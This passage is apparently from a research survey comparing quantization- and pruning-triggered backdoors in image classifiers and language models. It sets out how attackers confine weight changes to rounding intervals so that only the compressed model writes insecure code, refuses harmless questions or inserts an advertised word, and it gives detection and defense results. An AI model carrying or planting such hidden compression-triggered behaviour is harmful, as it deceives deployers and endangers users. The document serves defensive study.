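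Fewer bits make the attack easier because the intervals are wider. LLM.int8() rounds to one of 255 values, so with a scale of 1, rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.004. Cancelling the triggered output of 0.5 would take about 128 weights instead of three. Rows in a language model are long enough for this, but the attacker has less room. Intervals also widen with the scale. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, a small model for writing code, and its intervals are almost twice as wide. When Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained both models to write insecure code once quantized, the share of secure code fell by up to 80 percentage points in Phi-2 and 56 in StarCoder-1b.

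Hong and colleagues do not compute intervals. They train the full classifier together with quantized copies of itself, as Tian and colleagues do with pruned ones. In the notation used earlier, with f̂ᵢ as the copy quantized to i bits, they minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ·Σᵢ [α·ℓ(f(x_tr), y) + β·ℓ(f̂ᵢ(x_tr), t)]

This has no term for the quantized copies' accuracy on ordinary pictures, presumably because 8-bit rounding does little harm to it anyway.

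### What the attacker has to predict

An attacker who targets the three simple quantization methods has little to predict, because the rounding depends only on the weights and public code, and the user doesn't choose a sparsity level or calibration data. As long as every weight stays in its interval, the user's quantized model is identical to the one the attacker tested.

This guarantee can cover several methods at once if the attacker computes the intervals for each method and keeps every weight inside all of them. This leaves less room for the repair, so the full-precision model may hide the behaviour less well. When the repair of StarCoder-1b had to stay within the intervals for FP4 alone, 94.9% of the full-precision model's code was secure, compared with 79.8% when it had to stay within the intervals for all three methods. The quantized models were the same in both cases. The guarantee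 also doesn't ensure that the intervals are wide enough for a successful repair, which Egashira, Vero and colleagues could only establish by experiment.

The pruning attack on language models has no such guarantee. The attacker can expect pruning to remove nearly all the repair weights, but cannot predict the exact pruned model without knowing the user's settings.

Guo and colleagues' attack on 2:4 sparsity comes closest to the quantization guarantee. Their cap on the repair weights works like a rounding interval, because a repair weight can take any value below the cap and pruning will still set it to zero. But a quantization attacker can use nearly every weight for the repair, while Guo and colleagues cannot change the half that survives pruning.

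More elaborate quantization brings back some of the uncertainty. Methods such as GPTQ choose the stored values by minimising an error, often on calibration data. Egashira, Vero and colleagues left these methods out because attacking them would require a substantially different approach. They put llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, in the same group. *Mind the Gap* (2025) then attacked GGUF, llama.cpp's file format. The attack uses the quantization error, the difference between a weight and its rounded value, to estimate how far each weight can move.

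Calibration can also matter for image classifiers because users often quantize the activations as well as the weights. Tian and colleagues ignored the activations during training so that their attack would not depend on the user's calibration pictures, but it still did to some extent. When the user calibrated on photographs of house numbers instead of the training pictures, the average success rate fell from 90% to 80% for the distilled attack and from 99% to 76% for the standard attack.

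Hong and colleagues found that the attack also depends on the user's rounding scheme. A classifier trained to misbehave with a separate scale for each filter also misbehaved with one scale for the whole layer, but training for one scale per layer did not carry over to separate filter scales. Schemes that remove outliers before rounding left the backdoor about 99% effective at 8 bits and 71% at 4 bits. Another scheme, OMSE, reduced the backdoor's effectiveness to about 25%, but only when it also clipped the activations.

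### How far the weights move

Pruning changes a few weights a lot, while quantization changes nearly all of them a little. The table compares the root-mean-square change from quantization with that from deleting the smallest weights, averaged over all the weights, including those that do not change. It assumes that the weights follow a bell curve and that the largest is four standard deviations from zero. It also assumes that rounding errors are spread evenly over an interval, which gives them a root-mean-square size of the interval's width divided by √12.

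| Compression | Typical change per weight, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.009 |
| 10% magnitude pruning | 0.023 |
| 20% magnitude pruning | 0.065 |
| 4-bit quantization, evenly spaced values | 0.165 |
| 50% magnitude pruning | 0.267 |

Under these assumptions, 8-bit quantization moves the weights about as far as 5% pruning does, and 4-bit quantization about as far as 37% pruning. Real layers often have larger outliers, which widen the quantization intervals and so make quantization move the weights further.

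Evans and Tanner's bound applies to both pruning and quantization because it depends only on the size of the total change. A smaller change makes a prediction harder to flip, but not impossible. Rounding makes only small changes, but it can still be effective because the attacker can use almost all the weights.

The narrow intervals probably make quantization backdoors more fragile if the user alters the model first. Hong and colleagues removed theirs by fine-tuning the whole classifier on a small part of the training data before quantizing it. Retraining only the last layer for a new task was not enough. After quantization, the new classifier put 70% of triggered pictures in one class, although not the one the attacker had chosen. A pruning backdoor might survive full fine-tuning better, because ordinary training hardly changes which weights are smallest, but the pruning papers did not test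 this.

Random noise gave mixed results as a defense. Egashira, Vero and colleagues added a little noise to the weights of the attacked Phi-2 before 8-bit quantization, and the share of secure code rose from 18.5% to 97.5% with no clear loss on benchmarks. This was presumably enough noise to push many weights out of their intervals, but ten times as much ruined the model's ability to program. Hong and colleagues' backdoor still worked about 99% of the time after noise as large as the rounding errors. Noise looks less promising against pruning backdoors because it would have to lift the repair weights above the user's pruning threshold, and at 50% sparsity that much noise would probably damage the whole model.

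### Success rates on the same image classifiers

Tian and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they used the same networks, images and trigger for both attacks. The table shows results for their distilled attacks, with the standard deviation across five target classes in brackets. The last two columns give the percentage points of clean accuracy lost in compression.

| Dataset and network | ASR, 8-bit | ASR, pruned at 0.3 | Accuracy lost, 8-bit | Accuracy lost, pruned |
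| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.7 (0.2) | 89.5 (8.3) | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.0 (37.2) | 96.8 (1.5) | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 99.8 (0.1) | 91.0 (8.9) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 88.1 (19.8) | 92.8 (6.9) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.9 (0.1) | 99.4 (0.3) | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 73.9 (31.9) | 99.2 (0.2) | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Average | 90.2 | 94.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

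Pruning has the higher average, but this is weak evidence about which attack is stronger. The quantization attack either works almost perfectly or varies enormously between target classes, and an attacker can choose to publish a model on which it works. For the standard attacks, quantization has the higher average, at 99% compared with 93% for pruning. The quantization figures are from 2021, and Tian and colleagues revised them for the journal version.

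The difference in accuracy is more consistent, with quantization reducing accuracy less than pruning in all six cases. A deployer who checks only clean accuracy therefore has less reason to hesitate before using a quantized model. However, the comparison is between 8-bit quantization and the removal of whole filters, which is a relatively damaging form of pruning.

Evans and Tanner instead deleted individual weights, and also tested 4-bit quantization. Their table below gives success rates in percent. The last column shows the lowest tested sparsity at which the separate pruning attack passed their 70% threshold.

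| Dataset and network | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Sparsity needed by the pruning attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 14.8 | 91.8 | 78.2 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 90.3 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 24.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 11.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.8 | 96.8 | 93.7 | 10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 10% |
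| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 | 1.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.6 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 50% |

On CIFAR-10, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 respond in opposite ways to the two attacks. VGG16's backdoor stays inactive under 8-bit quantization, but in the pruning version of the attack, 10% sparsity activates it on 91.6% of triggered images. MobileNetV2's backdoor activates at 8 bits, but after 20% pruning it works on only 15.6% of triggered images. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights less than pruning does, which might explain the VGG16 result but cannot explain the MobileNetV2 one. Which weights the compression changes, and how well training has prepared them for it, must also matter.

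Evans and Tanner suggest that VGG16 learns the trigger less well on CIFAR-10 because that dataset has fewer images. But VGG16's results also vary widely on Tiny-ImageNet, where the 8-bit average is 73.4% with a standard deviation of 47.5 points, so the backdoor must have failed in some training runs. Hong and colleagues also had trouble with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where their backdoor worked on 29.3% of triggered images at full precision, 30.8% at 8 bits and 96.2% at 4 bits. The two results are not fully independent, because Evans and Tanner used Hong and colleagues' quantization code. Tian and colleagues' VGG-16 reached 99.7% at 8 bits, so the network's design can't be the whole explanation.

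The accuracy results also differ from Tian and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, Evans and Tanner's attacked classifiers lost 2.5 to 7.4 points at 4 bits but only 0.6 to 2.3 points at 50% sparsity. Much of the 4-bit loss comes from the quantization itself, since the control versions of AlexNet and MobileNetV2 lost 6.0 and 6.9 points. So 8-bit quantization reduces accuracy less than removing filters does, but crude 4-bit quantization can reduce it more than removing half of the individual weights.

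### How well the published classifier hides the backdoor

Before compression, even a tester who tried the right trigger would usually learn little from either kind of model. Tian and colleagues' distilled classifiers were at most 1.3 points less accurate on triggered pictures than on ordinary ones before quantization, and at most 1.1 points less accurate before pruning. In Evans and Tanner's experiments, each attack had one case where it conspicuously failed to stay hidden before compression. The quantization version of ResNet18 responded to 24.4% of triggered pictures on CIFAR-10, and the pruning version of MobileNetV2 responded to 27.0% on Tiny-ImageNet.

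Neither attack is clearly easier for backdoor detectors to find. On Tian and colleagues' distilled attacks, MNTD had an average AUC of 0.61 against pruning at a known rate and 0.67 against quantization, so the quantization attack was slightly easier to detect. But each combination of network and dataset had only five attacked classifiers and ten clean ones, which makes 50 attacked-clean pairs, so a gap of 0.06 amounts to about three pairs. Neural Cleanse gave the opposite order, with average AUCs of 0.51 for pruning and 0.43 for quantization.

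After compression, MNTD detected both attacks well on CIFAR-10, with AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00 for quantization and for pruning at a known rate. A deployer may still find the pruned model easier to test, because it has the same format as an ordinary model and existing detectors run on it unchanged. Neural Cleanse relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in the image affects the output, and rounding makes these zero almost everywhere. Tian and colleagues therefore did not run it on their quantized classifiers, although they mention a possible workaround.

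### Language models

The language-model attacks share two behaviours, refusing harmless questions and inserting "McDonald's" into answers. The table compares the 2024 quantization attack with Egashira and colleagues' pruning attack on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Each range covers all the quantization methods or pruning settings tested, and all figures are percentages of answers.

| Behaviour | Phi-2, quantization | Gemma-2b, quantization | Three models, pruning |
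| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals before compression | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5–2.1 |
| Refusals after compression | 23.4–29.3 | 25.9–39.1 | 21.4–98.7 |
| Inserted word before compression | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Inserted word after compression | 35.7–45.3 | 65.9–74.7 | 4.7–99.5 |

The pruning attack reaches much higher peak success, but the experiments differ too much to attribute this to pruning. The quantization attack used small models, while the pruning attack used models of 7 to 9 billion weights that had already been trained to follow instructions. Egashira and colleagues also found that many examples in the older refusal dataset did not produce refusals, which severely limited success, so they rebuilt it and strengthened the data for the inserted word. Both papers tested on 1,500 Dolly questions and could detect the inserted word without a judge, but the quantization paper used a version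 of GPT-4 to judge refusals and the pruning paper used GPT-4.1-mini.

Within each model, the quantization attack depends less on the user's choices than the pruning attack does. The largest gap between quantization methods was in the safety-trained Phi-3-mini, which inserted the word in 72.3% of answers under LLM.int8() and 46.7% under FP4. The pruned Llama-3.1 ranged from 4.7% to 98.8%. This fits the fact that the quantization attacker can check the result for every targeted method before publishing, while the pruning attacker has to predict it.

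The pruning paper's most alarming demonstration involved harmful answers, which the 2024 quantization paper did not test. The quantization paper's most alarming demonstration involved models trained to write insecure code. In full precision, 82.6% of the test programs written by the attacked StarCoder-3b were free of the targeted vulnerabilities, compared with 70.5% for the original model, so the attacked model looked more secure. Under LLM.int8(), the figure fell to 2.8%.

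### How many users are exposed

Quantization almost certainly exposes more people to attack than pruning does, although none of these papers reports how many users do either. Egashira, Vero and colleagues point out that Transformers, Hugging Face's main library, has built-in quantization, so users can apply it to any model they download. For phones, Tian and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all the major deep-learning frameworks supported 8-bit quantization.

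The corresponding evidence for pruning is weaker. Egashira and colleagues note that vLLM has more than 50,000 stars on GitHub, but these measure interest in the whole program, not its pruning tools. vLLM's developers have since dropped support for sparse models, partly for lack of user interest.

Quantization also lowers language models' benchmark scores less than pruning does, which gives users a reason to prefer it. The original Phi-2 scored 56.8 on MMLU in full precision and between 55.3 and 56.1 after quantization, a loss of at most 1.5 points. Pruning the original Qwen2.5-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered its average over five benchmarks from 71.2 to 57.0, a loss of 14.2 points. These results come from different models and tests.

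Many people who run a quantized model did not quantize it themselves. When a quantization method needs more computation, one party usually quantizes the model and shares the result. If that party quantized an attacked model without testing it, everyone who downloaded the result would get an active backdoor. Someone could share a pruned model in the same way.

Hong and colleagues also showed that an attacker can plant a quantization-triggered backdoor through federated learning, without publishing a model. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. The researchers simulated 100 participants, five of them malicious. After the five began sending harmful updates, the backdoor's success rate rose from 20% to 81% in the 4-bit version of the shared model but stayed below 20% in the full-precision version. The pruning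 papers did not try attacking through federated learning.

Zhan and colleagues' *All-in-One* attack targets pruning and quantization at once, so a user who quantizes the published model to avoid pruning-triggered attacks could still activate its backdoor.
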